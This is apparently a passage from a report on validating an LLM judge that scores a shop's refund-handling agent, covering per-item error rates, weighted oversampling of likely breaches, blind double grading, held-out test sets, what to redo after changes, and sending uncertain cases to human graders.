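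The paper recommends publishing the judge's rates of wrongful acceptance and wrongful rejection, both overall and for each checklist item. In this test, the judge accepted 10.4% of missing items and rejected 0.1% of items that were present. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so the rates for each item also show which ones to rewrite. The intervals should account for groups of similar cases, because 50 returns that depend on the same clause provide less information than 50 unrelated ones. The study used one judge and pass/fail items, but the recommendation also applies to a five-level rubric if the shop treats each dimension's cut-off as a pass mark.

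### A validation procedure

Before looking at any results, the shop should write down the claim it wants to test. The claim might be that the whole 95% interval for compliance lies above 90% and that graders find no payment to an unverified person. The shop should also fix the number of cases in advance. Ameur and colleagues simulated a team that recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every case, up to 3,000 cases. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the simulations. They also describe intervals that allow for constant checking, but these are wider.

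#### Choosing cases

A random sample may contain almost no serious breaches, so the shop should oversample cases where breaches are likely. Suppose the judge gives 50 of 1,000 cases a 1 or a 2. Graders read all 50 and find 40 serious breaches, then read a random 100 of the other 950 and find 2. Each of those 100 cases stands for 9.5 cases, so the estimated total is 40 + 19 = 59 breaches, or 5.9%. Without this weighting, the estimate would be 42 breaches in 150 cases, or 28%.

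Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the cases the judge scored well. Finding two breaches in a sample of 100 is compatible with anything from 2 to about 67 breaches in all 950. The shop can reduce this uncertainty by sampling more heavily from large refunds and requests for exceptions, as long as it records each case's chance of selection. Even so, rare breaches take a lot of work to find. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark, but had difficulty reaching its target of 100 confirmed violations, and its estimates of how many violations the scanner caught were imprecise.

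The sample should also include the lowest scores. *EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, keeps zero-scoring outputs in its human review because a judge's mistake matters most for those outputs. For the shop, a mistaken score of 1 could keep a good agent out of service.

#### Blind grading and a held-out test set

Graders should see the policy, the rubric and the transcript, but not the judge's score or the agent's name. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) removed both from its experts' sheets. It also drew 15 items from each of nine models and spread them across the judge's score levels, so that the experts checked the judge equally on strong and weak models. Two people should grade each case independently, and the shop should decide beforehand how to settle disagreements.

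The team should then divide the graded cases into two sets. It can use one set to revise the judge's prompt and choose scored examples, but should leave the other untouched until the final test. Arawjo notes that tools for building LLM judges rarely make this separation. Near-identical cases should stay in the same set, or the judge may pass the test because its prompt contains almost the same case. If the team revises the prompt after seeing the test results, it needs a new test set.

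#### Errors for each dimension

On the test set, the shop should report for each dimension how often the judge gives a 4 or 5 to cases that graders scored below 4, and how often it does the reverse. It should separately count the cases where graders gave a 1 and the judge gave at least a 4. It should report every figure with an uncertainty interval and, if it is comparing agents, separately for each agent.

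The dimensions don't all need the same number of human labels. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates that a study can use fewer human reviews overall by concentrating them where the judge predicts people's ratings badly. The shop might therefore need only a few labels for required checks but many for the clarity of explanations.

#### When something changes

The work needed after a change depends on which human scores remain valid.

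| What changed | Existing human scores | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The judge or its prompt | Still valid | Run the new judge on the same transcripts |
| The agent | Valid only for the old agent | Grade a fresh sample of the new agent's cases |
| The rubric | Out of date for the rewritten dimensions | Have graders and judge rescore those dimensions |
| The policy | Out of date wherever a changed clause applies | Grade new cases handled under the new policy |

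Changing the judge takes the least work because the team doesn't have to grade anything new, unless it has already used the test set to tune the new judge's prompt.

#### Sending uncertain cases to people

In daily use, the shop should send a case to a person when repeated calls to the judge give different scores, when the judge can't find the evidence it needs, or when a one-point difference in score would decide whether a large refund passes. The person's score replaces the judge's.

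These cases are unusually difficult, so the shop shouldn't use them to estimate the judge's general error rate. It also needs people to check a small random sample of the cases where the judge seemed certain, because no test for uncertainty would catch a systematic error.
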